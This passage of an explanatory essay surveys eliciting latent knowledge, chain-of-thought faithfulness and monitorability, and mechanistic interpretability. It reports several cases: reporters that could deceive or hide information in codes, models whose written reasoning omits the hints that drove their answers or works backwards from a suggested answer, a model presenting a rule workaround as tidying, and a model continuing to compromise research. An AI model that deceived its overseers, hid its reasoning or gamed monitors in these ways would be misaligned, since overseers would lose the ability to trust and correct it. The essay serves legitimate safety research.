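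A dishonest reporter could also search for a set of answers that passes every consistency check. The checks depend on what people can notice, so this search might take no more computation for a large predictor than for a small one. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and think that some check may make honesty the strategy that takes the least computation.

**Making the reporter useful to others.** Honest answers ought to help whoever receives them, so trainers could reward the reporter when its answers help another AI system guess the predictor's activations. But the two systems can then develop a code. The reporter might pass on information through its choice of words or, if it can only say yes or no, through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as questions about what is happening on the far side of the moon.

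Rewarding answers that help a person predict the next hour of video has a simpler flaw. If the thief has installed a perfect recording of the diamond in place, a person who is told that the diamond is gone may expect the video to show an empty pedestal. Someone who is told that it is still there will predict the video correctly, so the false answer is more useful for predicting it.

All these counterexamples describe reporters that training could produce, but nobody has shown that it would. Some also require a further substantial, pessimistic assumption, such as that a reporter can efficiently hide information in a consistent but false story about the world. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to several proposals because defeating them required an assumption of this kind.

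### When the predictor has no concept of a diamond

The direct translator's complexity depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, a short program can find the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. A predictor that works with atoms or physical fields would need a longer program. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases in which the predictor's calculations don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept. They call the task of matching the predictor's concepts to human ones ontology identification.

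This problem defeats the most ambitious plan for helping the human judge, in which people adopt the best predictive model training can find and reason with it themselves. That model may contain nothing that represents a diamond or a thief. Someone using it could predict every frame of the video and still not know whether the diamond was there.

Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to being given the code of a simulation that contains our world. People might find the right match between the code and everyday objects obvious once they saw it. But trainers need a procedure for recognising it, and nobody has one that works for every possible predictor.

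They make the task easier by asking only questions that already mean something to people and have a clear answer. Suppose a predictor represents only physical fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The predictor may have no state for "the same chair", but the reporter should still say yes if nothing has happened to the chair and no if someone has replaced it with a lookalike. In borderline cases, such as a diamond whose atoms are replaced one by one over many years, neither answer would count as a clear failure. The same goes for questions that rest on a mistaken theory, such as whether "miasma", or bad air, made the guests at a party ill.

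In 2021 the team could not say whether mismatched concepts made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and the people divide the world into the same variables, so their impossibility result holds even without a mismatch. They note that a large mismatch would make it unclear what counts as an honest answer.

### A dictionary that makes any answer true

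Even a reporter that translates the predictor's internal states could use the wrong dictionary. A dictionary here assigns a set of those states to each human phrase. Under a given dictionary, an answer is true of the predictor if the predictor's current state is in the set assigned to that answer.

Suppose the predictor has a different state for each of the five situations in the table, *s₁* to *s₅*. "On the pedestal" means *s₁* or *s₂* under the intended dictionary, and *s₁*, *s₂* or *s₅* under a rival. Both dictionaries agree with people's answers in the four training situations. But in *s₅*, when the thief installs the perfect recording, "the diamond is on the pedestal" is true only under the rival. There are 2⁵ = 32 sets of states the phrase could mean, and the four training answers rule out all but these two. In general, with *n* states and training answers for *k* of them, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ sets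 remain.

Gödel's completeness theorem supports a broader version of the objection. It implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. Almost any consistent set of answers is therefore "true" under some interpretation of a network with enough distinct states. Philosophers call a related worry about human languages the indeterminacy of translation.

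The objection shows that agreement with a dictionary is worthless as evidence unless something else determines which dictionary is correct. The most promising candidate is the way the predictor uses its states, which was also one of Harding's conditions for representation. For example, when a guard reaches for the diamond, the predictor might predict from *s₁* and *s₂* that the guard's hand will close on a stone, and from *s₅* that it will close on air. A dictionary that groups *s₅* with the other two leaves out this difference. Trainers could also get the reporter's training answers from interpretability researchers who have studied the predictor's internal states, instead of from people who have watched the video, or they could track each concept from the moment it appears in training. Both would require better interpretability methods than anyone has today.

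Testing how a state is used can also fail if the reporter controls the test. One prize proposal was to make the smallest change to the predictor that would reverse the reporter's answer, run the rest of the calculation, and check whether the later answers made sense. The Alignment Research Center replied that a dishonest reporter could detect such a change from one small part of the predictor and fabricate answers that fit it.

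### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early experimental version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 23 + 45 Alice accepts 68 and Bob accepts 78. They made 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of 12 question sets and eight base models.

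A probe trained only on Alice's prompts faces the same tie as the reporter in the vault. It could learn to read what is true or what the model is about to say, because for Alice these are the same. Bob's prompts show which it has learned. Mallen and colleagues measured the result as

*share of gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

where the floor comes from a probe trained to follow Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on true answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then had an average AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap.

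Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, but those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. This rule doesn't require knowing when the model is wrong. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no list of correct answers, recovered 54% of the gap when they fitted it to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, as its inventors intended.

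They also tried to detect Bob without working out which answers were true. They recorded the probes' usual outputs at each layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged unusual patterns. The best detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

These results are good evidence that a probe can generalise as a direct translator would, even when its training answers don't force it to. But the test was easy in important ways. The models had learned to state the truth in ordinary human terms when answering as Alice, and Bob followed a crude rule instead of modelling what a person would believe. When the researchers varied the wording of the prompts for one model, the average share recovered fell from 63% to 41%.

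### Newer tests

Later experiments tested whether knowledge that a model conceals can be recovered. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by many of the same researchers, studies three families of models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. Writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model finish it worked best in every setting. Since such a simple technique works, these models are probably poor stand-ins for one that hides its knowledge well.

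*Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the separate reporter with a second personality trained inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal states. *MechELK* (2026) combines several interpretability tools and reports finding the relevant knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Someone has to know the right answer to mark the model's answer as wrong, so this score can't show how well the method works on questions that people can't answer.

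Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, came closer to those conditions. They built datasets around three difficulties that methods would probably meet on tasks people can't supervise. They tested methods that use no correct answers, methods that learn from easy questions, and combinations of the two. The combinations sometimes did better, but no method did consistently well. Honest generalisation therefore happens in some experiments, but as of March 2026 nobody had a method that reliably produced it.

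### From translation to estimation

The Alignment Research Center has largely moved on from training reporters. Its overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, lists most of the approaches in the 2021 report as ones it is "no longer pursuing". Its next idea, from late 2022, was still meant to protect the diamond, but without translating the predictor's reasoning into human terms. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is about how to tell when the predictor predicts a picture of the diamond for an unusual reason. On an ordinary night, it predicts that picture because the diamond will be there. If a thief has replaced the camera feed, it predicts the same picture for a different reason. An alarm that responds to this change would protect the diamond even if nobody could say what the new reason was.

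This requires a definition of the "reason" for a prediction. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* looks for a mathematical one, based on explanations that a computer could use to check a network's behaviour rather than explanations in natural language. The approach might verify something about a network's internal process without putting it into human reasons.

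In 2025 the Alignment Research Center chose a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as learning more about a network's outputs than random testing can. Random tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a million, a thousand random tests will miss the failure 99.9% of the time. *Low probability estimation* explains the centre's "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that a method that uses the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

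*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's eventual plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is low enough. So far the work covers only simple networks with random weights, which are far from a network that can model a vault. The plan also needs a precise way to score outcomes. If the score depends only on how things look, an outcome where the diamond is stolen but the recording looks perfect still gets the top score. Detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons is currently optional in the plan, but it would be essential in the vault case.

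### Whether the worst case asks too much

Rejecting a method because of one imaginable failure is a strict standard. The centre conceded in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues also thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

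Mallen and colleagues point out that an imperfect reporter can still help, even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. If people miss 10% of thefts, a probe misses 25%, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 2.5% of thefts. A commenter on the centre's overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, liked its ideas but wanted a less ambitious programme that would test and improve the assumptions of existing interpretability work, rather than lay the foundation for a universal theory. The reply called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far.

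Christiano and colleagues' main reason for focusing on the worst case is timing. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outwit people may stop working soon after they can, and experiments on weaker systems might not reveal the problem beforehand. Imaginary cases are also quick to work through, and experimenters can learn what to look for from each counterexample even if nobody finds a complete solution. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The centre's later change of direction suggests that the original approach was harder than the team had hoped, though it doesn't show that the problem has no solution.

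The critics have the better argument about whether to use a reporter, because an imperfect check that catches some thefts is better than none. But the worst case is hard to dismiss if someone claims to have verified that a reporter is honest. A human simulator would also have a perfect record on questions that people can answer, so showing that a reporter is not one takes other evidence, such as interventions that show which of the predictor's states the reporter's answers depend on.

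## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Nobody has built a reporter that reliably translates a model's internal states, but most leading models already write a chain of thought, which reads like the output of such a reporter. They will also explain how they got an answer if a user asks afterwards. The chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model reads it while computing that answer, but the later explanation comes too late to affect it and may or may not describe correctly how the model reached it.

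### What makes a stated reason the real one

When a model explains itself, researchers usually test the explanation's faithfulness causally, with two conditions:

1. If the stated reason had been absent, the answer would have changed.
2. No factor that the explanation leaves out decided the answer.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measure how much part of a question matters by deleting it and running the model again:

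*influence of a part = difference between the answer to the whole question and the answer without that part*

In the footbridge example, the model cited the load limit in the report but relied on the words "recently rebuilt" in the engineer's question. The model still answers "safe" if the engineer deletes the load limit, but not if the engineer deletes "recently rebuilt". The explanation therefore fails both conditions.

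The first condition can be too strict when more than one reason is enough to produce the answer. If the load limit and a recent inspection would each have led the model to answer "safe", researchers have to delete both to see the answer change. Models also choose their tokens partly at random, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. The second condition is harder to establish, because each experiment rules out only the factor it removes.

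An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing. The load limit is a plausible reason for calling a bridge safe, so the false explanation would fool an engineer. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from a model's reasoning or actions whether it did a particular thing, such as cheat on a test. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose a model writes "the manager wants a yes, but the load limit settles it", when it actually said yes because the manager wanted it to. The stated reason is false, but the mention of the manager is enough to make a reader suspicious. A model might also record its real steps in a shorthand that nobody can read, in which case its reasoning would be faithful but a monitor couldn't use it.

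### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another and its output, and found two parallel paths. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the last digit of the total, 5. Together, the two results determine the answer. If the estimate allows any total from 88 to 97, for instance, 95 is the only one that ends in 5.

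When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does show that 95 is correct, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one. Ordinary training does nothing to make a model's explanation match its calculation. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to add by whatever internal method predicted the right total.

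That explanation came after the answer, so it is weak evidence about chains of thought. In a more worrying example from the same study, the researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine on its own. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and arrived at 4. The graph showed that it had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested 4 and the next step, multiplying by 5. (The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.) When the question used the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it worked forwards, as its text indicated. Someone who read only the two texts would have had no reason to trust one more than the other.

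### Planted hints

Researchers can test the second condition on a larger scale, without looking at activations, by adding a factor to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this design well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 thirteen kinds of multiple-choice reasoning problems. In some prompts, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A), and in others they had the user suggest an answer. When these cues pointed to a wrong option, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote reasoning to support the wrong answer. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

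Developers had not trained those older models to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, a visual mark beside the right option in the examples, and an answer in the file's metadata. They counted only cases in which the model chose the hinted option with the hint but a different one without it, and they corrected for switches expected by chance. Claude's written reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1's did in 39%. For hints whose use would be improper, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 20% and 29%.

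Claude's chains of thought averaged 2,064 tokens when they omitted the hint and 1,439 when they acknowledged it, so the models did not leave out the hints to save space. Further training that rewarded correct answers on difficult problems made acknowledgement more common at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

Because the experiment controls what changed, most of the switched answers can be attributed to the hint. A reader who took the written reasoning as a record of how the model chose those answers would be wrong about the factor that mattered. The reasoning could still be a good argument for the answer, just as a student who glanced at a neighbour's paper might still write a sound proof. It may omit the hint only because the model was asked to reason about chemistry and treated that as a request for chemistry alone.

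Explicit training may help more. Li and colleagues used the results of such deletions to train models to predict whether removing a hint from a question would change the answer, and to what. Although Qwen was the better explainer overall, each model explained itself better than it explained the other. The researchers take this as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. However, the explainer is a retrained copy describing the original model, and in this task it learns to predict only the hint's effect, not the steps between the hint and the answer.

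### When the steps have to be written down

The usual objection to the hint experiments is that their tasks are too easy. A model can use a suggested answer without writing anything, so its text can be about something else. If a task is too hard to do without writing, the steps the model needs must appear somewhere in the text.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and little in others. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with hints that were hard to decode. The models nearly always showed the decoding in their written reasoning.

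Chen and colleagues found that both models acknowledged hints less often on the harder set of questions, which seems to point the other way. But the hints were still easy to use, so a model could copy an answer from the metadata without doing the difficult reasoning.

A more serious limitation is that a model may need to write out its working for a task without needing to write down the factor that decides the answer. Suppose a model has to write out a long calculation to find the load a bridge can bear, and must choose between a cautious and a generous estimate of the steel's strength. It picks the generous one because the engineer's manager wants a favourable answer. Every number in the text matters to the answer, so the first condition holds throughout, but the model needed no written working to make that choice, so the reason for it need not appear. The reply is therefore a good reason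 to expect long plans to be visible in the text, but not every motive.

### Opaque serial depth

A model has to write out its reasoning when a task needs more than the model can do between one written token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure that limit. In a transformer, information passes upwards through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it again. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than one pass through the layers allows therefore has to go through the text.

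They count the steps by breaking the network's arithmetic into simple operations that each take at most two numbers, such as adding or multiplying. Operations that don't need each other's results happen at the same time. The depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums.

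They work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons, and one output:

- Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps.
- Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them up (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2), which takes 3 steps.

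The total is 9. Opaque serial depth is the longest such chain between two points that people can read, which in a transformer are the tokens. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate

*opaque serial depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens in the text)*

At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20. The 1-billion-parameter version has a depth of 4,490 steps, so a model with about 27 times as many parameters is only about 2.6 times as deep. By contrast, a chain of thought of a thousand tokens allows a calculation roughly a thousand times as deep, and people can read the text produced at every stage.

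These figures are upper limits, since someone might find a shorter way to reach the same result. They also count arithmetic operations, and a step that a person would recognise, such as carrying a digit, may take many operations. The measure doesn't limit how much a network does in parallel. Haiku's two paths for addition ran at the same time, and a hundred more could have run beside them without adding much depth.

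The measure is most useful for comparing designs. In a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next, the longest unwritten chain grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its logarithm. Some researchers have proposed models that feed their activations back in as "thoughts" without turning them into words. The depth rises drastically if people can't read those activations, and it has no limit if a model has a lasting memory that nobody can read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a specific version of the measure to accompany a proposal that AI companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow.

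### Less to read in 2026

The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down has risen quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra competition mathematics problems and let it write only the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the institute's estimate that Astra correctly answers half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, is 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

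In a separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. The researchers had too few hard tasks, so they had to add ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assume that Astra would fail them all. The exact figures are uncertain, but the direction is clear enough, and it matches what Lindsey reports of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

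OpenAI also measured how this affects monitorability. Astra performed a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The question was whether a planted hint had affected the answer, which steps Astra had taken on a problem with few routes to a solution, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, one that guesses scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

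Astra's chain of thought scored lower than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI found that most of the gap came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed where both models wrote at length. This roughly matches the necessity argument's prediction that the evidence disappears first from tasks the model no longer needs to reason through in writing.

On health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when it wrote as much, so length does not explain the whole difference. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion, much as in the 2023 experiments. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so on this test the answers had become more informative while the reasoning had become less so. In a coding test with an impossible requirement,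 Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI considers Astra's wording consistent with more motivated reasoning, though not necessarily deliberate.

The monitor's mistakes also affected the scores. In a test of whether a model asked for consent before acting, most of the misses that OpenAI reviewed by hand came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader, or from approval given in a part of the conversation that the monitor couldn't see. A monitorability score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor could raise it without any change to the model.

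OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the decline to the model's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps and its greater control over written reasoning on simpler tasks. It bases the finding on tests that explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring, but the system card also records the decline in tests without that request. Written reasoning is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer if the model can change that reasoning on request. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to follow instructions about their own chains of thought. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Astra followed such instructions 93% of the time and Sol 48%, though much less reliably over long stretches of reasoning.

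The network's design may also be a cause. Astra uses "recurrent depth", which generally means running some layers several times before producing a token. If a model like Gemma ran its whole stack four times per token, its opaque serial depth could be about four times as large. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the release, OpenAI says this technique has little or nothing to do with the loss of monitorability, but the commentator doubts it. Comparing a model trained with the technique to one trained without it would help settle this. Such a comparison is needed because depth measures only what a design makes possible, and two models with the same depth may have learned to use it very differently.

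Reading the chain of thought still helps with monitoring. OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better when they could read it than when they saw only a model's actions. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models took over a task where earlier steps had already compromised some research. A later version of Mythos Preview continued compromising it in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did so, its output was much more likely to be inconsistent with its chain of thought. In such cases, the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describing the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring as "progressively diminishing".

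Even the reasoning that models write down is becoming harder to read. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI noticed that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" in its chains of thought in ways that didn't fit their normal meanings. The AI Security Institute reports that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors. Its reasoning is generally still understandable, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning. The institute expects that some of these phrases would make sense with more context. It also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible late in long tasks.

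Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that such drift is possible because a model learns to write readable language mainly by imitating human text, while training on difficult problems rewards reasoning for being useful, whether or not people can follow it. They think imitation still has the stronger influence, but that this could change if developers greatly expand training on difficult problems. Their measure counts a token as a break in the hidden calculation only if people can understand it. If a hundred tokens in a row meant nothing to a reader, the hidden stretch could be about a hundred times as deep, even though the model had written every step down.

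## Explaining the computation, and whether only one explanation fits

Researchers judged Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers to be wrong because it did not match their attribution graph. The graph is also an explanation, so people can ask whether it is correct too. If several different accounts of a computation pass every test, it is unclear which one a faithful explanation has to match.

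In a mechanistic explanation, researchers claim that named parts of a network carry out the steps of a simpler algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides such an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the parts that carry out each step. In the paper's example of a network that recognises rectangles, some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles. Researchers need the "where" to know which part to intervene on when they test the explanation.

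### Swapping one state at a time

Causal abstraction is the most common standard for such explanations. It requires the network and the algorithm to respond to interventions in the same way. A researcher uses activation patching to replace a part's state with the state it has on another input, makes the matching change in the algorithm, and compares the answers. The usual score is

*accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree / all swaps tried*

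Suppose the footbridge has two identical strain sensors, each of which sends 1 if it detects an overload and 0 if it doesn't. A tiny network reports a fault when the sensors disagree:

*first neuron = left + right*

*second neuron = left + right − 1, or 0 if that is negative*

*output = first neuron − 2 × second neuron*

An output above 0.5 means "fault".

| Sensors detecting an overload | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
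|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the first neuron records whether at least one sensor detects an overload, the second records whether both do, and the network reports a fault if "at least one" is true and "both" is false. To test this, suppose both sensors detect an overload, and we replace the second neuron's 1 with the 0 it has when only the left sensor detects one. "Both" is now false, so the explanation predicts a fault. The output becomes 2 − 0 = 2, which means "fault", as predicted. Swaps like this can produce six combinations of the two neurons' states, and the explanation predicts the network's report correctly for all six.

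A rival explanation is that one neuron records "left only" and the other "right only", and that the network reports a fault if either is true. This algorithm also gives the right answer for every pair of sensor readings, so the network's answers alone can't rule it out. If it were the correct explanation, then when only the right sensor detects an overload, replacing the "right only" neuron's state with its state from the left-only case would make the fault report disappear. But each neuron has the same state in both cases, so the swap changes nothing and the fault report remains, which rules out this explanation.

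A third explanation also fits the results. The network may count the overload signals, store the count in both neurons together, and report a fault if the count is one. Swapping both neurons at once always produces the answer this explanation predicts. It makes no prediction about swapping one neuron alone, so the first explanation accounts for more of the swaps, but the results are consistent with both.

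Language models are far too large for anyone to write out such a table. Anthropic (2025) describes first finding features, then finding the circuits through which they interact. An attribution graph shows these features and interactions for a single prompt, and researchers test the graph by intervening on some of its features. Arora and colleagues trace circuits through neurons instead of learned features, and found that about 100 neurons control the model's output in a test of subject-verb agreement.

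### Forty-five thousand explanations of one gate

Méloux and colleagues trained a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on the same disagreement task, which logicians call XOR. The network was small enough for them to test almost every possible explanation.

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that get every answer right on their own, and then for every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from an algorithm and searched for places in the network that passed the swapping test. They had listed 56 algorithms for the task and tried two on this network. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

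Some of the explanations counted in these totals are compatible. Two circuits may differ only by a spare connection, or the network may contain two complete routes to the answer, in which case both circuits are real and a full explanation would include both. Different readings of the same circuit are harder to reconcile, because they assign different roles to the same neurons.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

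Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations that fit it, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope that fewer explanations fit language models, which use the same neurons for a vast range of tasks and may have less spare capacity for each. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show it.

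### When the map does the work

In the sensor network, each neuron's value can be read directly. Real networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers first apply a function called an alignment map to the activations and then swap parts of the result. The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated this map can be.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, a map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's intermediate steps itself, and label the activation with them. Another is, roughly, that for each possible answer, some state of the layer produces it, so the map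 can turn any swap into a state that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The perfect score then comes from the map's own computation, so people can't learn from it how the network reached its answer.

They confirmed this with untrained language models with random weights. The task was to finish sentences such as "Ann and Tom reached the bridge, and Tom gave the report to", where the right word is "Ann". The models can't do this, but with a flexible map they matched an algorithm for it on 100% of swaps.

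This makes the dictionary problem from the diamond vault worse. Many dictionaries could translate the predictor's states into human phrases, and the best hope of choosing between them was to look at how the predictor uses those states. Swapping states tests how the predictor uses them, but it can't identify the right dictionary if there is no limit on how complicated the dictionary can be.

As training progressed, Sutter and colleagues could get a perfect score with simpler maps. The map's simplicity therefore seems to provide information about what the network has learned, even when the score doesn't.

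### Choosing between explanations

The most direct remedy is to restrict the map, usually to weighted sums like those in a linear probe, so that the proof no longer applies. But a linear map will miss anything the network stores in a more complicated form, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. An easy safeguard, suggested by their results on untrained models, is to try the same kind of map on a random network and distrust any score that the random network matches.

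Researchers could also choose the simplest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. It seems arbitrary to them to dismiss a completely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. There is also no reason to expect training to favour what people find simple. For example, Haiku used two parallel paths when adding, although carrying the one is easier to describe.

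A stricter standard would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to show that anything it leaves out has no effect. This standard would favour the two-condition explanation of the sensor network over the counting explanation, which does not account for the states that single swaps produce.

Some philosophers of science would accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in terms of different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network.

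For checking a model's reasons, the pragmatic view is sound as long as the surviving explanations agree on the point being checked. If they all include the words "recently rebuilt" as a cause of the answer "safe", the engineer doesn't need to choose between them. If only some also include pressure from the engineer's manager, the engineer needs an experiment to distinguish between them before concluding anything about the model's honesty. The lack of a unique explanation is therefore a bigger problem for claims about a whole algorithm than for claims about a particular cause.

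### The unexplained remainder

Even a correct explanation may cover only a small part of what a model does. Researchers can estimate how much is missing by running the model with only the parts they can describe and measuring how much worse it predicts text. Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires several. Nanda broadly agreed in a reply, but warned that it is difficult to convert a rise in prediction error into an equivalent amount of computing power.

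Results for neurons are more encouraging. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts used for each token raised the model's average loss by only 2.9%.

But removing neurons that matter only rarely may barely raise the average loss. Suppose the model's loss is 2 per token, so that the 2.9% rise Tigges and colleagues measured is 0.058. If the model tells a planned lie at one token in 10,000, and removing the neurons responsible raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average rises by 0.0005, less than a hundredth of the measured rise. If the test text never prompted the model to lie, removing those neurons might not raise the loss at all.

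This is why no one can claim that a model contains no deception while part of it remains unexplained. The claim covers everything the model might do, including whatever the unexplained part contributes. That part would be harmless if it couldn't change the answer on any input, but average loss can't establish that. Developers could instead deploy only the part they understand. With the dictionaries of 2024, they would have lost most of the model's ability. With neurons they might lose much less, but someone would still have to understand how the remaining 7.8% work together.

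Nanda doubts that anyone will, so he does not expect interpretability to provide robust guarantees about a model, according to a 2025 podcast interview quoted in *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*.

### The dispute over neurons

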